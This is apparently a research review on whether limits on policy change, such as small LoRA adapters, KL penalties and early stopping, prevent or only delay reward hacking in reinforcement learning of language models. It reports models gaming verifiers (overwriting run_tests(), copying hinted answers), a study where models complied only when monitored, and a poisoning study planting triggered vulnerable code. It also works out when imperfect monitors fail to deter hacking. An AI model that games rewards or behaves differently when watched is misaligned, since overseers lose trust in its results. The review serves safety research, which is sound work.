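With GRPO on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. How big an improvement this was is unclear. The paper's text puts the untrained model at 76%, while its results table lists 88.2%, a figure from earlier work. Harder problems, where the model had more to gain, are more informative:

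| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 64.6% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 74.6% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 76.6% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 78.0% | 16.7% | 54.6% |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7% | 78.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

On average, training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning gave about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. Supervised training did much worse, reaching only 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Model size also mattered, as training 16 parameters in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave only 29% of the full improvement. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well.

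### From tasks to hacks

If 13 parameters are enough for most of the task, we shouldn't expect a rank limit of 8 or 32 to stop a model from learning a simple exploit. Consistent with this, the model learned the run_tests() hack with a rank-32 adapter. But Wong and colleagues didn't vary the rank, so we can't tell from their runs how small an adapter would have been enough.

Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits. Raising the hack rate to 79% of responses takes about 5 nats of KL divergence, or 7 bits. The two figures measure different things, but 208 bits is clearly enough storage. An update of that size can select one of at most 2²⁰⁸ policies, and whether any of them hacks depends on which 13 directions the update can move in.

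Morris and colleagues suggest that so few parameters are enough because the model already has the knowledge and training only has to change its style. They think a model may be able to learn to write longer answers with very few parameters, and longer answers help a lot in mathematics. If they are right, small adapters may be a poor safeguard against reward hacking, because length is also one of the features that policies most often exploit.

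The run_tests() hack is a change of habit too. Qwen3-4B could already write a short function with a given name, and training only taught it to do so here. The same few lines work on every problem, while an honest solution has to be different each time. Honest solutions are even harder to learn when the model lacks the skill. With LoRA, Kazakov and Javat got Qwen3 8B to 79% on hard mathematics problems but Llama 3.1 8B only to 2.7%, and their best alternative adapter got Llama only to 3.9%. A model in Llama's position would probably learn a loophole much more easily than the mathematics.

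All of this is still an inference, because both sets of experiments used rewards for correct final answers in mathematics, and neither included a planted loophole or a measurement of the hack rate.

### What a single direction can change

Other work has found broad changes in behaviour along a single direction in a model's activations. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward Gemma 2 27B for moral reasoning, which made it more resistant to prompts that use a persona to talk it out of its values. Adding one vector of 4,608 numbers to the untrained model's activations at one layer reproduced about 83% of that improvement. Against one attack, which wrapped the request in fiction, the vector reproduced only about 29%.

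The size of such a change is a poor predictor of its effect. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, the trained steering vectors raised an image generator's average score on a model of human preferences by 1.4 points, while random vectors of the same length lowered it by 4.7. In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, reinforcement learning on arithmetic changed the weights of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B by about 0.03% on average, but changed the activations in its last layer by about 25%. Random weight changes of the same size moved the deep activations roughly 100 times less.

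A rank-1 adapter is at least as flexible as a steering vector, because it adds a fixed direction, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. It could therefore learn to behave differently on prompts that mention a test function. These results make it plausible that a hack fits into one direction per layer, but only a training run with a flawed reward can show that it does.

### Hack rates at different ranks

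The closest thing to a direct test is *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford course project by Gernitis. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO, using LoRA ranks of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 as well as full fine-tuning, with three seeds for each. For one of the three rewards, which was easy to exploit, a second model scored each line of reasoning for how plausible it looked, without knowing the right answer, and the training code added up the scores.

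In all 18 runs with this reward, accuracy rose from about 38% to a peak between 46% and 51% at steps 20 to 40. The responses then grew longer until they reached the limit of 1,536 tokens and no longer contained an answer, and accuracy fell to zero by steps 60 to 80. Even a rank-1 adapter collapsed, so its small capacity did not prevent the collapse. With a reward for correct final answers, training did not collapse at any rank, and rank 1 ended at 55.0% accuracy, against 55.3% for full fine-tuning.

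The collapse wasn't purely a hack, which weakens the result. Because the code summed scores over many short lines, the advantages grew to about nine times their normal size around step 28, well before the responses reached the length limit. Gernitis thinks these oversized updates drove the policy towards the exploit. A more stable version of the same reward might show some effect of rank. All the runs also had a KL penalty with β = 0.05, and the test set had only 100 problems, too few to show small differences between ranks.

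*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) also found no effect of rank on an unwanted behaviour. Models learned to comply only when monitored, and the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance was 0.91 to 1.00 in every run at ranks 8, 16 and 32. Rank can matter more in supervised training. When *Poison with Style* (2026) trained a model to write vulnerable code in response to a hidden trigger, raising the rank from 4 to 32 increased the rate of one type of vulnerability from 53.5% to 64.3%.

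One experiment did find less hacking at lower rank, but it also chose the directions. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* first trains briefly on clean examples and records the main output directions in which each weight matrix changes. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each gradient that lies along the top 1, 5 or 10 of these trusted directions. The test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt:

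| Training | When hacking took over | True reward, peak | True reward after two passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Within about 50 steps | 0.505 | 0.00 |
| 1 trusted direction | Not within 400 steps | 0.522 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | Not before step 200 | 0.530 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | Not before step 200 | 0.541 | 0.510 |

The run with one direction learned the task about as well as the others and went the longest without hacking. A developer would hope for this result from a rank limit, but the method fixes the output direction in advance, while a rank-1 adapter can learn whichever direction earns the most reward. The paper has no runs restricted to random directions, which would show whether the benefit comes from using few directions or from using the right ones. Going by the batch settings, two passes through the data take only about 190 steps,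 so the last column stops just before the runs with 5 and 10 directions might have started to hack.

*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* kept the adapter's size fixed and varied only its starting values, using Qwen3-4B and the run_tests() loophole. Better starting values alone didn't prevent hacking. In the most successful version, one half of the adapter started in the direction that separates hacked from honest solutions, so that it would learn the hack. Resetting that half after training cut the hack rate from 53% to 20%. But a control with the directions reversed ended at 22%, so discarding half of what the model had learned may account for much of the drop. Each evaluation also used only 32 prompts.

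### Whether tight limits favour simple exploits

A limit that is too loose to exclude hacks might still affect which hacks a policy learns. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found signs that tight limits push a policy towards the crudest hacks. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using a fixed set of preference pairs and seven values of β to give different KL budgets.

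To see how much the policies relied on length, they sampled summaries from each one and fitted

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\gamma\,|y|+\text{error},$$

where |y| is the length of the summary. The left side is the policy's implicit reward, up to a constant factor: it is high for summaries that training made more probable. They then calculated R², the share of its variation that length explains. R² was higher for the smallest model than for the larger two, and higher for small KL budgets than for large ones at every model size. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize that a policy with limited capacity, whether from a small model or a small KL budget, relies more on simple features.

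A KL limit would plausibly still allow a hack such as making summaries a little longer, because that adds few nats of divergence when the reference policy already writes some long ones. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty raised proxy reward at a given divergence without raising gold reward.

But R² measures the share of the change that length explains, not the amount. If length explains 60% of the variation in a policy that has hardly changed, and 20% in one with ten times as much variation, it still explains more than three times as much variation in the second. Length would also explain some of the variation even if training never favoured it, because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. Each token in a policy's own samples adds a positive amount on average, so longer summaries tend to have higher log-ratios. Measuring how much longer the summaries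 became at equal quality would give better evidence.

The experiment also didn't limit the number of trainable parameters. A small model is less able to recognize a good summary, while a large model with a small adapter keeps all of its ability, so the result for model size is weak evidence about LoRA. The 1-billion-parameter model also changed more than the larger ones, reaching much higher KL divergence at the same β, and it began to overoptimize almost immediately.

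### Whether complex exploits need more room

Some exploits might require a model to write a convincing but false chain of reasoning, or to find a different shortcut for each problem. If such exploits need a larger update than crude ones, a tight limit would leave only the crude ones. That could help a developer, because crude hacks are easier to notice.

*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* contains a small test of one simple and one complex exploit. The task was addition and subtraction, and the checker also accepted the result of ignoring all the minus signs. At first the model never found this wrong answer. A later version of the test printed the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint, gave an example of copying it and used longer problems. Within about five training steps, the model copied the hint every time and its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

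In the next version, a response also had to contain at least four lines of working, which the checker didn't verify, so the exploit now required fake working that ended in the hinted number. The exploit never became common. The hack rate reached 6% once and then fell, while true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

The author attributes that result, which looks like support for the capacity view, to sampling. The model almost never sampled the disguised hack, so training had nothing to reinforce, and honest working was already common and earned the same reward. By this account, a larger update would not have helped. EleutherAI's models hardly learned to hack unless the prompt told them to look for hacks, perhaps for the same reason. Both exploits in the arithmetic test come from single runs of one very small model.

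Sampling also explains differences between exploits that are equally simple. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) secretly rewarded Llama 3.2 1B for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest, with a different word in each run:

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of the stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
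| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Writing "Tuesday" takes no more skill than writing "midnight", but it took over five times as long to learn. The starting rates are all multiples of 1 in 640, so the three rarest words may have appeared only one, two and three times, and their order is uncertain. With 128 responses per step, the "Tuesday" run produced 12,800 rewards in total.

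How quickly a model learns a hack also depends on the intended task. In a second set of runs, Prime Intellect rewarded a model for using the word "silver" and for following a list of writing rules. When the model got credit only for following every rule at once, which it almost never managed, half of its responses contained "silver" after 38 steps. When seven rules each earned partial credit, reaching that share took 77 steps. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the task and the hack compete for the little information each response provides. So a model can learn the hack instead of the task because it has stopped making progress on the task, even when it has ample room to learn both.

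### An experiment that would separate the explanations

"Simple" has had three meanings here. An exploit can be simple because the policy already samples it often, because it requires little KL divergence, or because a small change in the weights produces it. The first two are related because both depend on the exploit's starting probability. The size of the weight change needed is a separate matter, which an experiment could isolate by comparing a simple and a complex exploit that start with the same probability.

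The Leetcode environment would be a reasonable place to do this. The simple exploit could be overwriting run_tests(). For the complex one, the tests could use only very small inputs, so that a table of worked-out answers passes. The model would have to work out a new table for each problem. The experiment could then go as follows:

1. Train the starting model briefly on demonstrations until it uses each exploit in, say, 0.5% of responses, and give both the same reward.
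2. Train with 13 parameters, a few hundred, a rank-1 adapter, a rank-32 adapter and full fine-tuning, with about ten seeds each.
3. Choose the learning rate for each size with both loopholes closed. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a shared rate would be unfair.
4. Compare the rates of both hacks between checkpoints that solve the same share of problems honestly.

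The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Simple hack as the update shrinks | Complex hack as the update shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Tight limits favour simple exploits | More common | Less common |
| Complex exploits need more room | No change | Disappears below some size |
| Only starting probability and reward matter | No change | No change |

A rank limit would be a useful safeguard only if a hack disappeared at an update size where the model could still learn the task. Repeating the runs at several KL budgets with the same number of parameters would separately test the hypothesis of Rafailov and colleagues. For the smallest updates, the experimenter should also try several sets of random directions, because a hack that doesn't appear with one set of 13 might be easy to reach with another.

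## Whether limits prevent exploitation or postpone it

One argument holds that limits on policy change only postpone exploitation. If a verifier has a loophole that nobody fixes, a response that uses it earns full reward throughout training. On problems the policy can't solve, the loophole is the only way to earn reward, so each time the policy samples the hack, training makes it more probable. Limits restrict the size or speed of a change, and the hack often needs a smaller change than the task. A limit loose enough for the policy to learn the task would therefore also let it learn the hack, given enough time.

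A theorem gives some support to the view that limits postpone exploitation rather than prevent it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable on a set of policies if the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. If the set contains some policy and all the policies close enough to it, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is the same for all of them. Any KL budget above zero leaves such a set.

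One of their examples is a robot that can clean three rooms. Each room is worth 1 in true reward, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, the proxy never ranks a worse policy above a better one. If the robot can also clean a room some of the time, the proxy can rank them wrongly. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, has a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.6. Cleaning the attic half the time and the kitchen every time has a lower proxy reward of 0.5 but a higher true reward of 1.5.

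A finite set of policies has a nontrivial unhackable proxy, provided that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition in a correction. Storing weights as 16-bit numbers makes the set of policies finite, but nothing ensures that the developer's proxy is unhackable.

The theorem shows only that there is a pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. Training might never move from the better policy to the worse one, and within a tight KL limit the difference between them may be tiny. So no KL limit makes a flawed proxy perfectly safe, but this is a weaker claim than saying that limits only postpone exploitation.

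### Where training would end up

Whether "postpone" is the right word depends on what the policy would become if training never stopped.

| Limit | Where unlimited training would lead | Does "postpone" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty with fixed β and reference policy | A fixed mix of responses, which depends on β | No, unless β is too small to contain the hack |
| Early stopping | The same policy as without the limit, if training resumes | Yes |
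| Small learning rate, clipping | Roughly the same policy, after more steps | Mostly |
| LoRA, frozen layers | Any behaviour that the trainable weights can produce | No, the hack is either reachable or not |

In the earlier example, where the hack is the only way to earn a reward on the prompt, a correctly applied KL penalty with β = 0.5 keeps the hack below 1% however long training lasts, while β = 0.05 can only slow it down. Lowering β during training or resetting the reference policy changes the policy that training converges to, so a hack that the original penalty would have prevented can end up only delayed.

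A limit that prevents hacking can also prevent much of the improvement on the task. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained a model with the run_tests() loophole, and without a limit the hack rate reached 49.8% on prompts that matched the training prompt. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the hack but also kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. The paper's own regularizer suppressed the hack and kept the accuracy gains, so not every limit that lets the model learn the task also lets it learn the hack.

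Early stopping keeps the hack from developing further unless the developer later resumes training on the same reward, in which case the hack continues from where it left off. A smaller learning rate mostly delays the hack, although Li and colleagues found that very large steps can lead to a different policy altogether.

When a LoRA run shows no hacking, the reason is hard to determine. Wahi distinguishes what a class of policies can represent from what an optimizer finds in it. The adapter may be unable to represent the hack, or training may not have found it yet. Evidence from rank-1 adapters and 13-parameter updates suggests that adapters can usually represent simple hacks.

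Some methods that restrict neither distance nor time also postpone hacking. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* also reports results from its loophole experiment with the gradient penalty from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and with sharpness-aware minimization, which also favours flat optima. After one pass through the data, true reward was 0.19 with ordinary training, 0.39 with the gradient penalty and 0.44 with sharpness-aware minimization. After two passes it was zero for all three. The two methods may well have failed to prevent hacking because this loophole was itself a flat optimum.

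### When accepted errors gain ground

The postponement view assumes that an exploit keeps becoming more common as long as it is rewarded. Moya and colleagues work out when that happens. They consider exact gradient ascent on the reward from a fixed verifier that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, called hacks. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. G denotes correct responses, H hacks and N rejected responses. For each group, let s be the gradient of the log of its total probability, which points in the direction in weight space that increases that probability fastest.

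The derivation takes three steps:

1. The odds of a hack against a correct response are q/(1 − q). If g is the gradient of the reward, the logarithm of these odds changes at the rate (s_H − s_G)·g.
2. The probabilities of the three groups add up to one, which allows g to be written as p(1 − p)[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H − s_N].
3. Substituting this into the rate and collecting terms gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=p(1-p)\Big[\underbrace{(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)}_{\text{leakage}}+\underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big].$$

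The hacked share grows exactly when the sum in brackets is positive. Leakage is positive when the weight changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. This could happen if a hack requires only the part of a correct response that is easiest to learn, such as copying a number from the prompt. Leakage can also be negative, in which case learning the task favours correct responses over hacks.

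Hack bias is never negative. Hacks contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so the more common they are, the harder training pushes towards them. That creates a feedback loop, because a larger q means a larger bias, which makes q grow faster. If leakage is negative, the loop has a tipping point at

$$q=\frac{-\text{leakage}}{\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2}.$$

In the simplest case, a prompt has one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own logit. Leakage is then −1 and the squared distance is 2, so the tipping point is one half. If the policy starts with 30% hacks and 20% correct answers, the ratio of hacks to correct answers rises. If those starting percentages are reversed, the ratio falls, even though hacks are still rewarded and nothing limits how much the policy can change.

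So exploitation isn't inevitable even without a limit. But a real model's gradients change during training, and the tipping point moves with them. Moya and colleagues point out that the condition describes only the current moment, so growth may not continue.

It also leaves out features of actual training that may matter a lot. At the start of the Leetcode run, hack attempts were at most about 0.45% as common as correct solutions, so hack bias must have been close to zero. The hack still grew, either because leakage was positive or because GRPO, unlike exact gradient ascent on the reward, gives extra weight to rare successes.

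The hacked share can grow without overoptimization. If a response is accepted with probability p, and a share q of accepted responses are hacked, the probability of a correct response is p(1 − q). This falls only when the loss from a higher q exceeds the gain from a higher p. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.3, raising p by one percentage point adds 0.7 points of correctness, while raising q by one point removes 0.5. If both happen together, correctness still rises.

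In a test on a real language model, hacks almost completely replaced correct responses. Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended in the right two digits and was otherwise wrong, so copying the hint was a hack. The model first trained on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

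### Swapping the labels

Moya and colleagues prove that no controller relying on the training record alone can be guaranteed to hold back only the hacks. A controller is any rule that uses this record to adjust the updates. The record includes every prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients. To succeed, a controller must make hacks less probable without making correct responses less probable, for as long as any hacks remain.

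Take a prompt on which the verifier accepts both "37" and "42", and suppose the starting policy sometimes gives each.

1. Suppose that 42 is correct and 37 is a hack. Now swap the labels, so that 37 is correct and 42 is the hack. The verifier's verdicts are consistent with both labellings, since it accepts both answers either way.
2. Run training once under each labelling, with the same starting weights and the same random choices. The policy samples the same responses and the verifier returns the same rewards. The controller sees the same record, so it makes the same adjustment. Both runs therefore produce the same new policy, and the argument repeats at every later step.
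3. Under the original labelling, the controller must lower the probability of 37 and must not lower that of 42. Under the swapped labelling, it must lower the probability of 42 and must not lower that of 37.
4. The two runs are identical, so the controller would have to lower the probability of 37 and not lower it. It fails under at least one labelling.

The full proof swaps the labels of all accepted responses at once. A longer record doesn't help, and neither does a controller that acts at random. A KL penalty, like the gradient penalty, is also a controller in this sense, because it depends on the policy and the reference policy, which are the same under both labellings.

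The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible labelling, but it doesn't imply failure in any particular case. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, when each prompt had its own accepted error, ordinary training using only the verifier's verdicts made those errors rarer and raised accuracy. For the Leetcode problems, the swapped labelling would count rigged tests as correct and working programs as hacks. That labelling is plainly wrong, but a developer who rejects it is using information that isn't in the record. Auditing some accepted responses also supplies such information.

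The theorem also concerns making hacks rarer, which most limits aren't designed to do. A strong KL penalty can keep hacks from becoming much more common under either labelling, as the KL and Pinsker bounds show, but it also keeps the correct answer from becoming much more common. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the mix of hacks and correct answers among the reference policy's accepted responses, which can't be determined from the training record.

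### Little warning before a shift

If limits only postpone exploitation, how suddenly it begins matters. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that the change can be abrupt. The study designed nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments (traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose and an Atari game) and trained policies whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger policies got less true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop came with a sudden change in behaviour.

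In one case, only policies above a certain size learned the kind of on-ramp blocking that Laidlaw and colleagues describe. Smaller ones let the car merge by slightly slowing the highway traffic. In the Atari game, the researchers varied training time rather than policy size, and true reward rose along with the proxy at first, then fell as training continued.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy, but this was unreliable. Each of their three detectors did little better than guessing on at least one of five tasks, ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time.

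These were small networks trained from scratch, and the abrupt shifts appeared as policies grew larger, not as one policy trained for longer. The result therefore matters more for a developer who reuses one model's limit on another. A stopping step or learning rate that was safe for a small model may not be safe for a larger one that can find a strategy the small one couldn't.

### Exploits that take over and exploits that fade

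More recent experiments on language models show that the outcome depends heavily on the exploit. For *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models for 500 steps on sums of several decimal numbers and built specific errors into the verifier. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Before training, the two main models solved 21% and 16% of the problems. The table shows how many they solved afterwards:

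| Wrong answers that the verifier accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of them, chosen at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Those within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Those in a response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Those in a response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did little harm, because a policy can't exploit them. When the verifier accepted near misses, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost all responses then earned full reward, so training had little left to reinforce and accuracy levelled off. Delaying exploitation would help in such a run, because the policy still learns arithmetic until the reward saturates. But Egashira and colleagues didn't test this, since they didn't vary any limit on how much the policy could change.

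With "python", the policy learned to write code and then make up its output, which destroyed its ability to do the sums. "Certainly" was less harmful because the policy could start with that word and still reason correctly.

To separate the two cases, the researchers calculated each exploit's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that responses containing the exploit would have had under an exact verifier, so it is positive if the exploit tends to accompany correct answers. They then trained models with verifiers that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs with OLMo show the pattern:

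| Accepted phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The last row is a counterexample to the claim that a policy will eventually learn any exploit that earns reward. The verifier accepted every response containing "let me verify", yet the policy stopped using the phrase. Responses with the phrase were more often wrong, so as the policy learned to do the sums, it produced the phrase less often and had fewer chances to learn that the phrase was enough. With "reason step by", which had almost the same conditional advantage but was twice as common at the start, the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

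A low starting frequency doesn't guarantee that an exploit fades, though. The run_tests() hack started far below 5.9% and still became dominant. The difference may be how much reward a policy can earn without the exploit. A policy can learn to get about 90% of these sums right, while the Leetcode policy was still failing most of its problems when the hack began to spread.

Reducing the reward for an exploit enough also stopped it. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the error at all. The view that limits only postpone exploitation is therefore most convincing when an exploit earns as much reward as honest success and is much easier to achieve.

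### A constrained agent can gain from a flawed proxy

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the most general argument for limits. It compares an agent that fully optimizes a proxy with one constrained by a KL penalty.

They prove that an unconstrained agent will do worse than a threshold they call catastrophic unless its proxy contains a minimum number of bits of information about the true reward. This minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the proxy must cover in case some turn out to be unattainable. They suggest that a coding agent's proxy could need terabytes of information for each of millions or billions of outcomes. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes, or of different clusters of similar outcomes, are independent. Under that assumption,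 a proxy can generalize little from one case to another, so the real requirement could be much lower.

The constrained agent chooses a distribution P over policies that maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{proxy reward}]-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0),$$

where P₀ is spread evenly over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. This is the usual KL-penalized objective with β = 1/λ. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the proxy may contain, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the agent gets more true reward than P₀ does. The only condition is that some of the policies in P₀ might really be better than others. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

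The reason is easiest to see when λ is small. The optimal P multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λ × proxy reward) and rescales, so at λ = 0 the true reward V changes at the rate

$$\frac{dV}{d\lambda}=\mathrm{Cov}_{P_0}(\text{proxy reward},\ \text{true reward}).$$

If the proxy reward and the true reward are positively correlated across the agent's current behavior, optimizing the proxy by a small enough amount must improve the true reward. Optimizing it fully can still make the true reward much worse, because the agent's behavior shifts to where the correlation no longer holds.

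For a fixed KL penalty, this answers the view that limits only postpone exploitation. The constrained agent has already reached its optimum, so its gain doesn't wear off with more training. But the theorem only shows that a suitable proxy and λ exist. It doesn't provide a way to find λ or to check whether a given proxy is suitable. If the policy never solves a problem and the verifier accepts only hacks, the covariance is zero or negative, and optimizing the proxy slightly gains nothing.

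Marklund and colleagues also acknowledge that constraining an agent limits how much value it can produce. A developer who wants a more capable model will be tempted to lower β with each new version. The penalty prevents exploitation at any given β, but repeatedly lowering β could still lead to it.

### Using the time gained

A limit that only postpones a hack can still be useful if the developer repairs the reward in the meantime. Marklund and colleagues recommend updating the proxy throughout training, using feedback on the agent's behavior and having the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. Gao and colleagues calculated that replacing a reward model partway through a run should raise the final true reward, but they didn't test this.

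Slower training gives people more chances to notice a hack before it becomes common. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of responses the policy writes while its hack rate climbs from, say, 1% to 10%, so someone who reads a fixed share of the responses would see about twice as many hacks during that climb. However, the same progress takes twice as much computation, and the extra time doesn't help if people look only at the reward curve.

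How soon a faulty reward must be repaired depends on the exploit. Egashira and colleagues tried alternating the faulty verifier with an exact one. For errors that only made accuracy level off, using the exact verifier in one step out of ten undid most of the harm. For "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took the exact verifier in every second step. In most of these runs the policy kept the exploit anyway and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, so a developer who repairs a reward late should still check whether the policy uses the exploit.

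## Limits compared with better information about the goal

A limit on policy change restricts good and bad changes alike, because it contains no information about which accepted responses are correct. A developer can also get that information by monitoring for hacks, auditing accepted responses, repairing the verifier or collecting new preference data. Prompt KL regularization and the gradient penalty reduced hacking without this information, but the impossibility theorem of Moya and colleagues means that no such method can have a general guarantee.

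### Penalizing hacks or screening them out

The researchers who built the run_tests environment also used it to compare ways of stopping the hack. In most of these methods, a monitor flagged responses that looked like hacks. Training then either subtracted 3 points from each flagged response's reward (as much as passing the tests earns) or left the response out of the update.

The perfect monitor ran the complete original tests. To imitate weaker monitors, the researchers flipped 10% or 30% of its labels. They also tried a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. Each combination had three runs:

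| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| 90% accurate | 15% on average; one run hacked | – |
| Probe | 0%; no run hacked | One run hacked |
| Language model as judge | No run above 20% | Two runs hacked |

With the perfect monitor, both methods also led to better programming than training without the loophole did, which surprised the researchers. But a developer who could safely run the complete tests would use them as the reward. The result therefore shows that training can remove the hack without reducing programming ability, but it doesn't give the developer a practical way to do this.

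The 90%-accurate monitor failed in one run because the penalty was too small. A hack that the monitor missed earned 3.5 points and one that it caught earned 0.5, so the average hack earned

$$0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 3.5=0.8,$$

while an honest failure usually earned 0.5. Hacking was still the better choice on problems the model couldn't solve. Suppose more generally that a monitor flags a share r of hacks and a share f of honest responses. With a gain of 3 points from hacking, an average hack earns less than an average honest failure only if the penalty P satisfies

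$$P>\frac{3}{r-f}.$$

For r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the penalty P must exceed 3.75. The researchers suggest 4, but they warn that a larger penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. A penalty below the threshold can still work. With the 70%-accurate monitor, the threshold is 7.5, yet no run with a 3-point penalty ended with a hacking rate above 20%. GRPO compares each response with its whole group, so on problems the model sometimes solves, hacks are also compared with honest successes.

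Accuracy isn't a complete measure of a monitor either. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training but did better than the 90%-accurate monitor. The judge was right only about half the time, but it flagged 85% to 95% of hacks, enough for the penalty to give some protection, though programming performance got worse. Across all runs, final programming performance rose with monitor accuracy (correlation of 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening). At equal accuracy, screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more performance than penalties did but let more runs hack.

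The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which the prompt asks for the hack during training but not afterwards. It gave modest protection that varied a lot between runs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which adds the medical environment, reports that the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a hackable reward, with no significant increase in hacking.

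### Correcting the update with audits

A monitor judges every response. If checking is expensive, the developer can audit a random sample instead. Moya and colleagues use such audits to correct each update, in a method called projected audit correction:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the verifier accepts some of them.
2. The developer audits each accepted response with probability ρ. An audit reveals whether the response is really correct.
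3. From the audited hacks, the training code estimates h, the direction in weight space that raises the probability of hacks fastest. Each audited hack counts 1/ρ times, to make up for the hacks that nobody audited.
4. From all the responses, it estimates g, the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest.
5. It removes the part of h that lies along g, which leaves

$$v=h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g.$$

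6. It makes the ordinary update and then takes a step of similar length in the direction −v.

Step 5 protects correct responses. Hacks and correct responses often share features, so an update that makes hacks rarer could make correct responses rarer too. Moving along −v leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, to a first approximation. If the verifier accepts every correct response, each accepted response is either correct or a hack, so any probability that hacks lose goes to correct responses.

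Moya and colleagues also prove a bound on q, the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Let λ be the strength of the correction, κ a measure of how effectively it acts on hacks, and D an upper limit on how strongly ordinary training favours hacks. Then

$$q(t)\le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0)+\frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\big(1-e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\big).$$

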